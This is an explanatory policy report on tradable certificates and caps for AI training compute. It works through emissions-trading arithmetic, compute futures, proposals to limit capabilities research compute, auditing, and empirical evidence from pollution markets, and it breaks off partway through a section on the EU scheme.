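# Tradable certificates for AI training compute: caps, credit discounts and set-asides that reduce total use

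## How tradable certificates limit an activity

A tradable compute certificate is a right to use a stated amount of computing power to train artificial intelligence, which its holder can either use or sell. The idea comes from emissions trading, in which a government requires polluters to hold a certificate for every tonne they emit and lets them trade the certificates. The European Union has run a large carbon trading scheme since 2005. Advocates of compute certificates hope they could limit the computing power used to train new AI models, or at least slow its growth. Whether they would depends largely on the design, because not all tradable certificates limit total use.

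### Two factories and 140 certificates

Suppose two factories, A and B, each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. A regulator issues 140 certificates, 70 to each factory, and requires each factory to hand in one certificate at the end of the year for every tonne it emitted. Together the factories must cut 60 tonnes. Cutting a tonne costs A $20, but B has already made the easy improvements, so cutting another tonne costs it $80.

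If the law forbids trade, each factory cuts 30 tonnes. A spends $600 and B spends $2,400, for a total of $3,000. If the law allows trade, A gains by cutting more than it must and selling the spare certificates at any price above $20, while B gains by buying them at any price below $80. Suppose B buys 30 certificates from A at $50 each. A now cuts 60 tonnes for $1,200 and receives $1,500, so it ends up $300 ahead instead of $600 down, a gain of $900. B cuts nothing and pays $1,500, which is $900 less than its own cuts would have cost. Trade reduces the total cost of cutting 60 tonnes from $3,000 to $1,200.

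Total emissions are 140 tonnes with or without trade, because the number of certificates determines how much the two factories emit together. Trade determines which factory makes the cuts and what they cost. If the regulator had issued 200 certificates, neither factory would have cut its emissions and the certificates would have been worth nothing. The total also holds only if the regulator can count the tonnes and penalise a factory that holds too few certificates.

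### Allowances, credits and rates

Whether an instrument is a permit, a credit or a certificate makes a large difference to the total amount of an activity, though people often use the three words interchangeably. A trader may hardly notice the difference, since each has a price and a buyer.

The 140 certificates in the example are *allowances*. The regulator issues them in advance under a *fixed cap*, which limits how much all participants together may emit in a period. If a third factory, C, opens and wants to emit 50 tonnes, it has to buy allowances from A or B. The price rises, but the total stays at 140. Some schemes permit *banking*, in which participants keep unused allowances for a later year. Emissions in a single year can then exceed that year's cap, but total emissions over the years cannot exceed the number of allowances issued.

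In a *credit* system, the regulator gives each factory a *baseline*, say 70 tonnes, and at the end of the year awards one credit for every tonne by which the factory stayed below it. A factory above its baseline must buy credits to cover the excess. With A at 40 tonnes and B at 100, A earns 30 credits, B needs 30, and the total is again 140. But when C opens, the regulator has to give it a baseline too. If that baseline is 50 tonnes, the permitted total rises to 190.

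The limit on total emissions is even weaker when the seller of credits is a volunteer with no obligation of its own and the buyer is a firm under a cap elsewhere. Each credit lets the buyer emit one tonne above its cap. Suppose the regulator sets a baseline of 100 tonnes for the seller, A, when A's emissions were going to fall to 90 anyway because it had lost a customer. A cuts a further 10 tonnes, emits 80 and collects 20 credits, which the buyer uses to emit 20 tonnes more. Because A's real cut was only 10 tonnes, total emissions are 10 tonnes higher than without the credits, even though both firms followed the rules. Even an accurate baseline would only keep total emissions unchanged, because the buyer would emit one more tonne for each tonne A cut.

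A *rate-based standard* sets a limit per unit of output. If A and B each make 100 machines a year and the standard is 0.7 tonnes per machine, the permitted total is 0.7 × 200 = 140 tonnes. A factory that beats the standard can sell its margin to one that misses it. If both factories double their output, the permitted total doubles to 280 tonnes. The total can rise even if the regulator tightens the rate. If output grows by 50 percent and the regulator lowers the rate by 20 percent, the permitted total still rises by 20 percent (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2).

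| Design | When a firm gets its certificates | Permitted total for A and B | Permitted total if both double their output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances under a fixed cap | In advance | 140 tonnes | 140 tonnes |
| Credits against baselines of 70 tonnes, binding on both firms | Afterwards, for staying below the baseline | 140 tonnes | 140 tonnes if the regulator leaves the baselines alone, more if it raises them |
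| Rate-based standard of 0.7 tonnes per machine | Afterwards, for beating the rate | 140 tonnes | 280 tonnes |

Only a fixed cap limits total use by design. A crediting scheme can also do so if it covers everyone and the regulator never raises the sum of the baselines, but it is then effectively a fixed cap. A rate-based standard limits total use only while output stays constant.

### Net and absolute reduction

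"Reduction" has two meanings in this field. A *net reduction* means that total use, after all trades, is lower than it would have been without the scheme. An *absolute reduction* means that total use is lower than in an earlier year.

In the example of A and B, the two emit 200 tonnes between them this year, and growing orders would raise that to 300 tonnes next year without a scheme. If the regulator sets a cap of 240, next year's emissions are 60 tonnes lower than they would have been, a net reduction of a fifth. The scheme has worked, even though emissions are 40 tonnes higher than this year's. Emissions can also fall without the scheme causing it. If a recession alone would have cut them to 150 tonnes, a cap of 180 causes none of the absolute reduction of 50 tonnes.

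Net reductions are also harder to check than absolute ones. An absolute reduction can be checked with two measurements, but a net reduction requires one measurement and an estimate of what would have happened without the scheme, which people with money at stake will dispute. Christoph's opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, reports that emissions under the EU scheme have fallen by roughly 47 percent. This is an absolute reduction, and it doesn't show how much of the fall the scheme caused.

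When an activity is growing quickly, the designer of a scheme has to decide early whether it should deliver an absolute reduction or a net reduction. A cap set below this year's level gives an absolute reduction if the regulator can enforce it. A cap set above this year's level can still give a large net reduction if it is below the level the activity would otherwise have reached.

### What there is to count in AI

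Emissions schemes count tonnes, and the usual candidate for AI is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve, and most of the work is multiplication and addition. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP is a quantity of work, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶.

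Regulators have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for training runs. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, give it as an example of a threshold that can go out of date quickly. Such a threshold determines which individual runs a rule covers, but it doesn't limit total compute use. A hundred runs just below it would together use nearly 10²⁸ operations.

Heim and colleagues argue that governments can govern compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI, for four reasons. Large training projects are detectable, since they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Compute is excludable because a supplier can withhold a physical chip, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to keep from anyone. The supply chain is narrow, with a few firms, often just one, dominating steps such as chip design and fabrication.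 Finally, compute is quantifiable. Christoph adds that cloud companies already meter, log and bill their customers' use by the GPU-hour, which is one hour on one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work.

This is a fairly strong case that someone could count compute, although converting GPU-hours to FLOP depends on the chip and how fully it is used. The case that compute is the right thing to count is weaker. In many areas of AI, researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute increases. These laws are the reason to expect that limiting compute would also limit what models can do. But Heim and colleagues also point out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability, so a cap fixed at the same number of FLOP would allow more capable models each year.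 Some specialised systems can also fall below the cap. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models will probably still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as scaling continues to improve performance. They conclude that compute controls suit risks from a small number of very large models.

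The summary also lists dangers, including leaks of commercial secrets and abuse of power by whoever controls the resource. It discloses that several of the full study's nineteen authors work at OpenAI, a company that any such rule would cover.

Compute differs from the two factories most in how fast its use grows. Heim and colleagues found that the compute behind notable AI models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Their figure describes individual models and is now some years old, so it doesn't measure total use today, but it can illustrate the arithmetic. If total use doubled every six months, it would quadruple in a year. A cap that let it only double would achieve a net reduction of half compared with having no cap, even though total use rose.

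Unlike a FLOP, a tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same harm whoever emits it. Christoph acknowledges this ("Compute is not harm") and offers, as a framework to imagine, a scheme in which the number of permits a developer owes depends on an independent assessment of its safeguards. Heim and colleagues mention another possible way to control the quantity of compute, in which a government or an alliance of governments would buy a large reserve and release or withhold it to influence the pace of AI progress. They say that many of the mechanisms in the full study have had only cursory investigation.

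### Compute futures are something else

Compute certificates are easy to confuse with compute futures, which several exchanges were preparing in 2026. A future is a contract that fixes a price now for a later date. In August, the American derivatives exchange CME Group (2026) announced two futures on the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Each contract represents a month's rent of one type of chip and follows an index of hourly prices from the firm Silicon Data.

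Suppose a developer expects to rent an H100 for a month next year and buys a future at $2.00 an hour. When the month arrives, the index is at $2.50. The developer pays its cloud company $2.50 an hour and collects the 50-cent difference from the other side of the contract, about $365 over 730 hours, so it has in effect paid $2.00 an hour. The contract settles in cash, so no chip changes hands. The developer could have rented the chip without the future, and nothing limits how many hours anyone else can rent. If futures affect total use at all, they probably raise it, because predictable prices make data centres easier to finance. Supporters in the US government want futures for much the same reason. Michael Selig, who chairs the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, said in a statement to Reuters and other media that America could not win the AI race without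 a robust derivatives market for compute.

His agency has nevertheless delayed the contracts, and the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) explains its concerns. Buyers and sellers agree most prices in private, and those prices vary widely by provider, region and form of contract. A few dominant firms may be able to move them. There is also no agreement on the underlying commodity, which could be an hour on a particular chip or a volume of text that a model processes. US law forbids exchanges from listing contracts that are readily open to manipulation, and the CFTC's preliminary view is that compute may still lack the standardisation and liquidity of an ordinary commodity. Comments closed on 20 October, according to Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026), and Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives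 as AI economy expands* (2026) reports more than 100 responses.

CME had planned to start trading on 5 October. The CFTC first extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November (정, 2026, *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*). The Chinese financial portal 金融界 reported in *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) that CME agreed on 4 November to another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. Trading is therefore unlikely to start before early 2027. Sources disagree on whether a similar product already trades elsewhere. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, described the prediction market Kalshi as already offering one, while 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫* lists Kalshi among the firms that have only announced plans.

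Only some of the CFTC's doubts would apply to certificates. A regulator that issues certificates defines the unit, so the certificates are interchangeable and traders have no reason to dispute what the commodity is. The problem of having only a few large firms in the market is harder to avoid, because the companies that can sway chip rental prices would include some of the largest certificate holders.

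## Choosing what a compute certificate counts and how to check it

A regulator that issues compute certificates must first decide which computing they cover. AI companies use much the same chips to train models, run experiments that improve their methods, and perform *inference* (running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks). A certificate could cover one or all of these uses, and the proposals published in 2026 differ widely on this.

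### Training, inference or research

Christoph would cover only what he calls high-stakes training runs. A regulator would identify these by their compute and by other signs of how capable the model will be, and would cap the total compute available for these runs in a period. Developers would hold tradable permits in units of compute. Christoph acknowledges that regulators may struggle to define a high-stakes run and that developers could split their work into pieces below the threshold.

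In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) instead propose allowances that cover inference for consumers but not training. They want to cut AI's energy use and give smaller companies something to sell, but they fear that a blanket cap on computing for AI development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They also say that inference is the main source of revenue for companies such as OpenAI and causes a disproportionate share of AI's emissions. Companies would receive the allowances for free, because Bornstein and Bedi expect them to relocate if they had to pay.

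Each company's allocation is A = O × B × C, where O is the number of operations the company performs, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is a factor that the regulator can raise or lower for individual companies. Suppose a company performs 1,000 units of operations, the benchmark is one unit of power for each, and C is 1. The company receives 1,000 allowances. If its chips need only 0.8 units of power for each unit of operations, it uses 800 allowances and can either sell the other 200 or use them to increase its operations to 1,250 units.

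These allowances therefore limit electricity rather than operations. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and total operations to fall with it. Their formula doesn't imply that operations will fall, because a company can perform as many as before if the benchmark and the company's power use per operation both halve. However, they do prove that companies in a simple model use fewer operations once allowances have a price.

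A cap on inference could backfire for anyone who wants to limit training. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that training a leading model takes close to 10²⁷ operations. They also estimate that OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day at about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations each, or roughly 7 × 10²⁶ a year. An inference cap would thus exempt training, which uses about as much compute as the inference it covers, and a company that ran short of inference allowances could switch its spare chips to training.

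Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to move chips in the opposite direction. They would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research and development (R&D). This includes training more capable models, experimenting with algorithms and data, producing training data, and running any internal inference that supports this work. In their illustration, a company cuts this share from 66 to 20 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent.

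In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and that governments should therefore use it to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

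Dean and Larsen's limit on the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research involves no certificates. Companies could not simply trade percentage points, because one point equals 10,000 chips at a company with a million chips but 1,000 at a company with 100,000. To create a market, a regulator would have to convert each company's share into a quantity, such as hours on a standard chip. A share limit also lets a company expand capabilities research whenever it adds chips.

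The AI Futures Project, the research group that hosts the blog version, has also considered minimum shares for other uses. Its *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities. The group concedes that a constant share adds most of the extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. It would rather slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety work.

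In the group's longer-term scenario, Plan A, countries would count machines instead of operations. They would cap their total production of compute and robots and auction tradable permits to build them, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). The paper treats the permits as a kind of tax on capital and argues that it would be harder to evade than an ordinary one, because companies would have to pay before building anything. Chips are also easier to count than operations. But a permit to build a chip doesn't restrict how it is used, so the owner could still move it from serving customers to training.

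| Proposal | What it counts | What it limits | What an inspector has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute in high-stakes training runs | The total for all developers, after risk weighting | Which runs are high-stakes, how much compute they use and how good the developer's safeguards are |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power used for consumer inference | Each company's use beyond its allowances | How much power and how many operations inference takes |
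| Dean and Larsen | Compute for capabilities R&D | Its share of each company's compute | The purpose of each workload |
| Plan A | Newly built compute and robots | Total production in each country | How many machines companies build |

Some proposals avoid counting research compute. Under a deployment lag, a company could use only models at least, say, nine months old in its AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

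There is no consensus that governments should do any of this yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments first specify when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and only then give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI anyway and worries that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody develops a better one first.

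### How risk weights change the total

In Christoph's scheme, the independent assessment of a developer's safeguards would set a multiplier on the number of permits the developer owes. For a run of 100 units, a developer would owe 80 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 120 with a multiplier of 1.2. Developers would therefore have a financial reason to invest in security and testing.

The drawback is that the amount of compute developers can use no longer depends only on the number of permits. If a regulator issues N permits and the average multiplier is m, weighted by how much compute each developer uses, the permitted total is N/m. With 100 permits and an average multiplier of 0.8, developers may use 100/0.8 = 125 units. Generous safety ratings raise the limit just as extra permits would. A regulator that expected an average of 0.8 and wanted a total of 100 units could issue only 80 permits.

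Trade can loosen the cap further. Suppose developer A has a multiplier of 0.5 and developer B has one of 1.5. Each permit covers two units of compute for A but two-thirds of a unit for B. If each holds 50 permits, A can use 100 units and B about 33, so the total is 133 even though the two multipliers average 1. If a unit of compute is worth the same to both developers, A can afford to pay three times as much for a permit as B. If A buys all of B's permits, the total rises to 200 units.

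Whether this is a flaw depends on how well the multipliers measure danger. If each unit of A's compute is only a third as dangerous as B's, then 200 units used by A are no more dangerous than 67 used by B, and the scheme has limited danger as intended. But it would be hard for an evaluator to measure danger that accurately. The AI Futures Project regards risk thresholds as the ideal form of regulation, but it warns that companies will pressure assessors to find their systems safe, and that a malicious government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked.

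Christoph answers that financial regulators already manage similar problems when they require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. He concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none, but offers no evidence on how well the banks' risk weights have worked. A more cautious regulator could keep his incentive by never setting a multiplier below 1. The safest developers would then owe one permit per unit and everyone else would owe more, so 100 permits could never cover more than 100 units.

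### When one buyer assembles a very large run

A tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it, so it matters little who buys the certificates in a carbon market. Training compute is different because all the operations in a run go into a single model. If scaling laws continue to hold, one run of 10²⁶ operations will probably produce a more capable model than any of ten separate runs of 10²⁵, though the total compute is the same.

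Suppose five developers each train one model with 24 units of compute, for a total of 120. A regulator then issues 100 one-unit certificates, 20 to each developer. Four developers each sell 15 certificates to the fifth, which now holds 80 and uses them all on one run. Total use has fallen from 120 units to 100, but the largest run has grown from 24 units to 80. If the main danger comes from the most capable model, the scheme may have increased it.

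The buyer might have built a run of that size without a scheme by buying more chips. But trade gives it another way to do so while its rivals' shares shrink, and certificates will tend to go to whoever expects to earn the most from them. Christoph presents this as an advantage because scarce compute would go to its most valuable uses, but in AI the most valuable use may well be the largest run.

Total compute use still matters if the danger comes from how quickly the whole field advances, or from how many developers can build a capable model. Small experiments also use compute, and their results improve later models. None of the three proposals measures how much of the danger comes from the largest run and how much from everything else, so a designer has good reason to limit both.

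### Ceilings on single runs

A *per-run ceiling* limits the size of any one training run, however many certificates the developer holds. With a ceiling of 24 units, a developer with 80 certificates could use them for three runs of 24 units and one of 8, but not for one run of 80. A ceiling doesn't limit total use by itself, so it can supplement the cap but not replace it.

Most proposed ceilings allow a developer to exceed them if it accepts supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends that governments authorise only developers under oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems, and gives 10²⁶ operations as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny. The paper argues that this would burden few companies, because only a handful can afford such runs, and those few attempt them only once or twice a year. War on the Rocks' *Proving the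 Negative* examines a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that bans any run above a stated size unless the country declares it in advance and allows monitoring.

Neither arrangement would prevent a buyer from assembling an enormous run. The hypothetical agreement is meant to warn each side about what the other is training, and it allows development to continue. The threshold in the 2025 paper is meant to rise over time so that it continues to affect only a small number of systems. That suits a rule for choosing which systems to scrutinize, but it would defeat a rule meant to limit the size of runs.

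Some have also called for an absolute limit. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The letter set its limit by a model's power instead of its compute, so an inspector would have had to predict how capable a model would be before it was trained. A ceiling in FLOP avoids that problem. The article also describes a newer proposal to prevent frontier training by replacing ordinary AI chips with chips that can only run existing models.

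Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, objects that limiting only training runs leaves researchers free to keep improving their algorithms. The unused improvements accumulate into what he calls a "software overhang". When a regulator finally approves a larger run, the new model may be far more capable than the last, and competitors may already have stolen the improved methods. He therefore prefers to restrict research compute as well. The objection is weaker against a permanent ceiling, which would never allow a larger run to use all the accumulated improvements at once. But the regulator would have to keep lowering the ceiling as algorithms improved.

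A training run is hard to define because developers often train an existing model further or use one model's output to train another. If each stage had its own ceiling, a developer could exceed the intended limit by splitting the training into stages. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add up all the computing in a model's history and decide how much of the computing behind its training data to include. A strict rule could count the same operations many times, because hundreds of later models may be built from one original.

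A less rigid alternative would be to require more certificates per unit for large runs. Suppose developers owed one certificate for each of the first 20 units in a run and three for each unit after that. The buyer with 80 certificates could then train with 40 units, using 20 certificates for the first 20 units and 60 for the next 20. A rich enough buyer could still train a larger run, but each additional unit would use three certificates, so total compute use would fall as the largest run grew.

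### Adding up different chips

The American trading programme for sulphur dioxide sets a high standard for measurement. Most coal-fired power stations in the programme have instruments in their smokestacks that continuously record the concentration of the gas and the flow of exhaust. These two readings give the mass emitted, so regulators don't need to know what the electricity was used for. If an instrument fails, the rules substitute an estimate that becomes less favourable to the operator the more often data are missing, which gives the operator a reason to keep the instruments running.

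Simple totals of chip use could come fairly close to this standard. Dean and Larsen would first have each company log every workload in a database, with its GPU-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also record the code and data used. For inference jobs, it would show which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results were used in training.

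The company would then convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as the H100-equivalent, which is an hour on Nvidia's H100. If another chip does twice as much work per hour, 1,000 hours on it count as 2,000 H100-equivalent hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has used a similar method to combine sales of 24 types of chip from six makers, multiplying the number sold of each type by a standard measure of its processing performance.

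No single number describes how fast a chip is. Bornstein and Bedi, for instance, give the H100's maximum speed as 133.8 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is the rating of its general-purpose circuits. Nvidia rates the specialised circuits that perform most of the matrix multiplication in AI at roughly 990 trillion, more than seven times as high. Which of two chips is faster can also depend on the precision of the numbers or on how quickly a job needs data from memory. If the official ratio understated what a chip could do in training, developers would favour that chip and get more training out of each certificate.

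Chip-hours also don't measure how well a company uses its chips. A developer that raises its chips from 40 to 50 percent of their maximum speed performs 25 percent more operations in the same hours. A certificate in FLOP would count the increase, but the regulator would need to know what each chip did as well as how long it ran. A certificate in chip-hours would be easier to check, but the same cap would allow more computation as companies used their chips better. Dean and Larsen would at least have companies publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders could challenge them.

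### Deciding what a workload is for

An auditor who enforces a limit on capabilities research, unlike the operator of a smokestack monitor, must know what the computing is for, and meters cannot show this. Even training and inference are hard to tell apart from outside. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training the next model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes.

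Dean and Larsen propose that AI systems and people work together to sort the logged workloads. They would count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult and that many cases are borderline. Their priority is to stop companies from using the exempt category for work that greatly advances their models.

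In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say that restricting the activities a good definition covers should slow AI progress substantially, even after companies have changed or relabelled their work to escape the restrictions. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these criteria, but it would leave no exempt compute for safety research or for serving the public. Westover and Sheffield therefore accept a more complicated definition, but they would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than exempt a project that speeds up AI. They also suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development if these prove too hard to judge.

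The AI Futures Project's August proposal would largely avoid the question for safety research by requiring publication. A company could use its reserved safety compute for capabilities research, but it would have to pay for the work and share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the results. But researchers might avoid studying the company's newest models and methods for fear of revealing them, which would make the safety work less useful. The group therefore suggests allowing some redactions and starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies misuse all of it. It would raise the minimum to about 25 percent only if the arrangement produced useful safety research without much progress in capabilities.

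Inference has a similar boundary problem, because a model's outputs for customers can become training data for the next model. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from others. Dean and Larsen instead list inference that feeds back into training separately and count it towards capabilities. Bornstein and Bedi would also need a rule for this boundary, since under their scheme a company could save allowances by describing inference as part of training.

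### Disclosure, audit and the 6 percent estimate

Dean and Larsen call their proposed reports verified compute allocation disclosures. Every two weeks, for example, a company would publish how it divided its compute, how it arrived at the figures, how large the error might be and which discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The first reports could be part of the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Later reports should go into financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability. Dean and Larsen expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully.

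Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the exempt compute were misclassified, 30 independent draws would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2 percent were misclassified, the chance would be about 45 percent in one report, but nearly 100 percent over a year of fortnightly reports. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was misclassified.

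An outside auditor would verify each disclosure. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the company uses its visible compute as claimed and has no hidden compute. Misclassified work and undeclared chips are the main weaknesses of any scheme, since both escape the limit. Lifland argues that ceilings on training runs depend on the same checks, because a company could otherwise do a forbidden run on unmonitored chips. He says his overall confidence in these arguments is medium.

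Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would withstand companies determined to evade it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under heavy pressure, but this is an estimate for a proposed system, not a trial result. The effect of the error also depends on what the 6 percent is a percentage of. If it refers to all of a company's compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities might really be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than a 15 percent cap allows. If it refers only to the capabilities compute, the true figure would be just under 16 percent. With either error, a scheme intended to halve capabilities research could still work, but one intended to reduce it by 5 percent could not be shown to have achieved anything.

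Independent estimates could show that a company's reports leave out a large amount of compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI rent or use, and gives a range for each figure that Epoch AI considers 90 percent likely to contain the true value. Epoch AI keeps these estimates separate from its figures for chip ownership because developers rent much of the compute they use. A certificate scheme would have to specify whether the owner or the user of the chips owes the certificates. Otherwise, a cloud company and its customer might each assume that the other owed them.

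Closer inspection would reduce the error but would also reveal more about the companies. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) includes the size of a developer's training and inference compute among the claims that a verification system could confirm. Confirming a total need not reveal much, and War on the Rocks describes cryptographic methods that could let chips attest to how they were used without disclosing the details of training. But to judge whether an experiment improves capabilities, an auditor may have to read the code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A similar conflict helped keep underground explosions out of the 1963 nuclear test ban, because seismologists could not always distinguish them from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

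## Setting a fixed cap: what emissions markets achieved

Christoph bases much of his case for compute permits on the 47 percent fall in emissions under the EU scheme. The figure is sound. *Dual CO2 mitigations with diminishing margins* gives a fall of 47.6 percent between 2005, when the scheme began, and 2023, and the European Commission now puts it at about half, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. But the scheme was not the only cause.

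Economic conditions explain part of the fall in emissions. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, found that emissions from the country's industrial plants in the scheme fell by 5.5 percent in 2025 and attributes this largely to the weak economy. Cheaper and cleaner energy explains another part. Emissions from power stations across the EU fell by nearly 11 percent in 2024, and The Brussels Times' *EU power, industry emissions fall as carbon trading system expands* lists more wind and solar power and a continued shift from coal to gas among the reasons. A carbon price encourages both changes, so the scheme probably deserves some of the credit. But governments also subsidised renewable energy directly, and gas prices change for many other reasons.

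Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, write that European emissions had been declining for some time as the economy changed and firms used energy more efficiently, and that the 2008 recession cut them further. They call it "a futile exercise" to judge emissions trading by a country's or sector's total emissions. To estimate a net reduction, researchers need to compare polluters in the scheme with similar ones outside it.

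### Comparing plants inside and outside a market

The fall in emissions under a market can overstate the market's effect, as in Los Angeles. In 1994 the region's air-quality regulator replaced more than 40 detailed rules with RECLAIM, a market covering 392 facilities that emitted nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. By 2005 emissions at these facilities had fallen by 72 percent from their level before the programme. Emissions at other Californian facilities, which remained under conventional rules, had fallen by 62 percent.

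Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, estimated the effect of RECLAIM by comparing each facility in the market with the most similar ones outside it. The comparison facilities were in the same industry, had similar past emissions, and were in counties that also violated the federal ozone standard. By this estimate, emissions at the RECLAIM facilities were about 20 percent lower than they would have been under conventional regulation. The reduction compared with no regulation at all was probably larger.

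The estimate assumes that Los Angeles would otherwise have tightened its old rules at about the same pace as the rest of California, which nobody can check. Some industries had few facilities of a similar size outside the market. About a third of the facilities in RECLAIM and more than half of those outside it failed to report emissions in at least one year.

The NOx Budget Program limited nitrogen oxide emissions in the eastern United States only in the summer, when the gases form the most ozone. *Defensive Investments and the Demand for Air Quality* (Deschênes, Greenstone and Shapiro, 2017) compared summer with winter, participating states with other states, and the years before and after the programme began, and found that the programme reduced emissions and ozone. A recession or a change in fuel prices would usually affect both seasons, so the winter figures help to separate such effects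 from the programme's. The main weakness of the comparison is that power stations in different states can supply the same customers. If a plant outside the programme produced more electricity because a plant inside it produced less, the comparison would overstate the reduction.

In both programmes regulators chose which plants had to join, and those plants may have differed from the rest in ways that no researcher observed. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with a randomised trial, reported in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to create a market for particulates, the fine dust from burning coal and other solid fuels. The trial covered 318 large plants around the city of Surat, most of them in the textile industry. The researchers randomly assigned 162 to the market and left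 156 under the existing rules.

The market ran for ten periods of four to six weeks between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break during the pandemic. The regulator capped total emissions, gave the plants 80 percent of the allowances for free and sold the rest at auction. Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than plants outside it, according to Greenstone and colleagues. Converting their logarithmic estimates exactly gives slightly smaller reductions of about 16 to 27 percent. The range is wide because many plants failed to transmit data for days or weeks at a time, and the result depends on how the researchers filled the gaps.

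The trial changed enforcement as well as introducing a cap. Under the old rules, 66 percent of the plants later assigned to the market had met the pollution standard, but once in the market, they held enough allowances 99 percent of the time. Both groups had instruments that measured emissions continuously, and an earlier trial had found that the instruments alone made no difference. But the regulator could fine plants based on these readings only if they were in the market. Greenstone and colleagues attribute the lower emissions to this better compliance, an initial cap that was stricter than the old rules, and the regulator's later cuts to the cap. As with factories A and B, trade mainly affected the cost, and Greenstone and colleagues estimate that it reduced the plants' variable cost of limiting emissions by 11 percent.

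### The effect of the European scheme

The EU scheme's entry rules assign some firms to it almost at random. A plant that burns fuel must join if its capacity is at least 20 megawatts. A firm with one 25-megawatt plant and one 5-megawatt plant is therefore in the scheme, while a firm with two 15-megawatt plants is not, although both firms have 30 megawatts in total.

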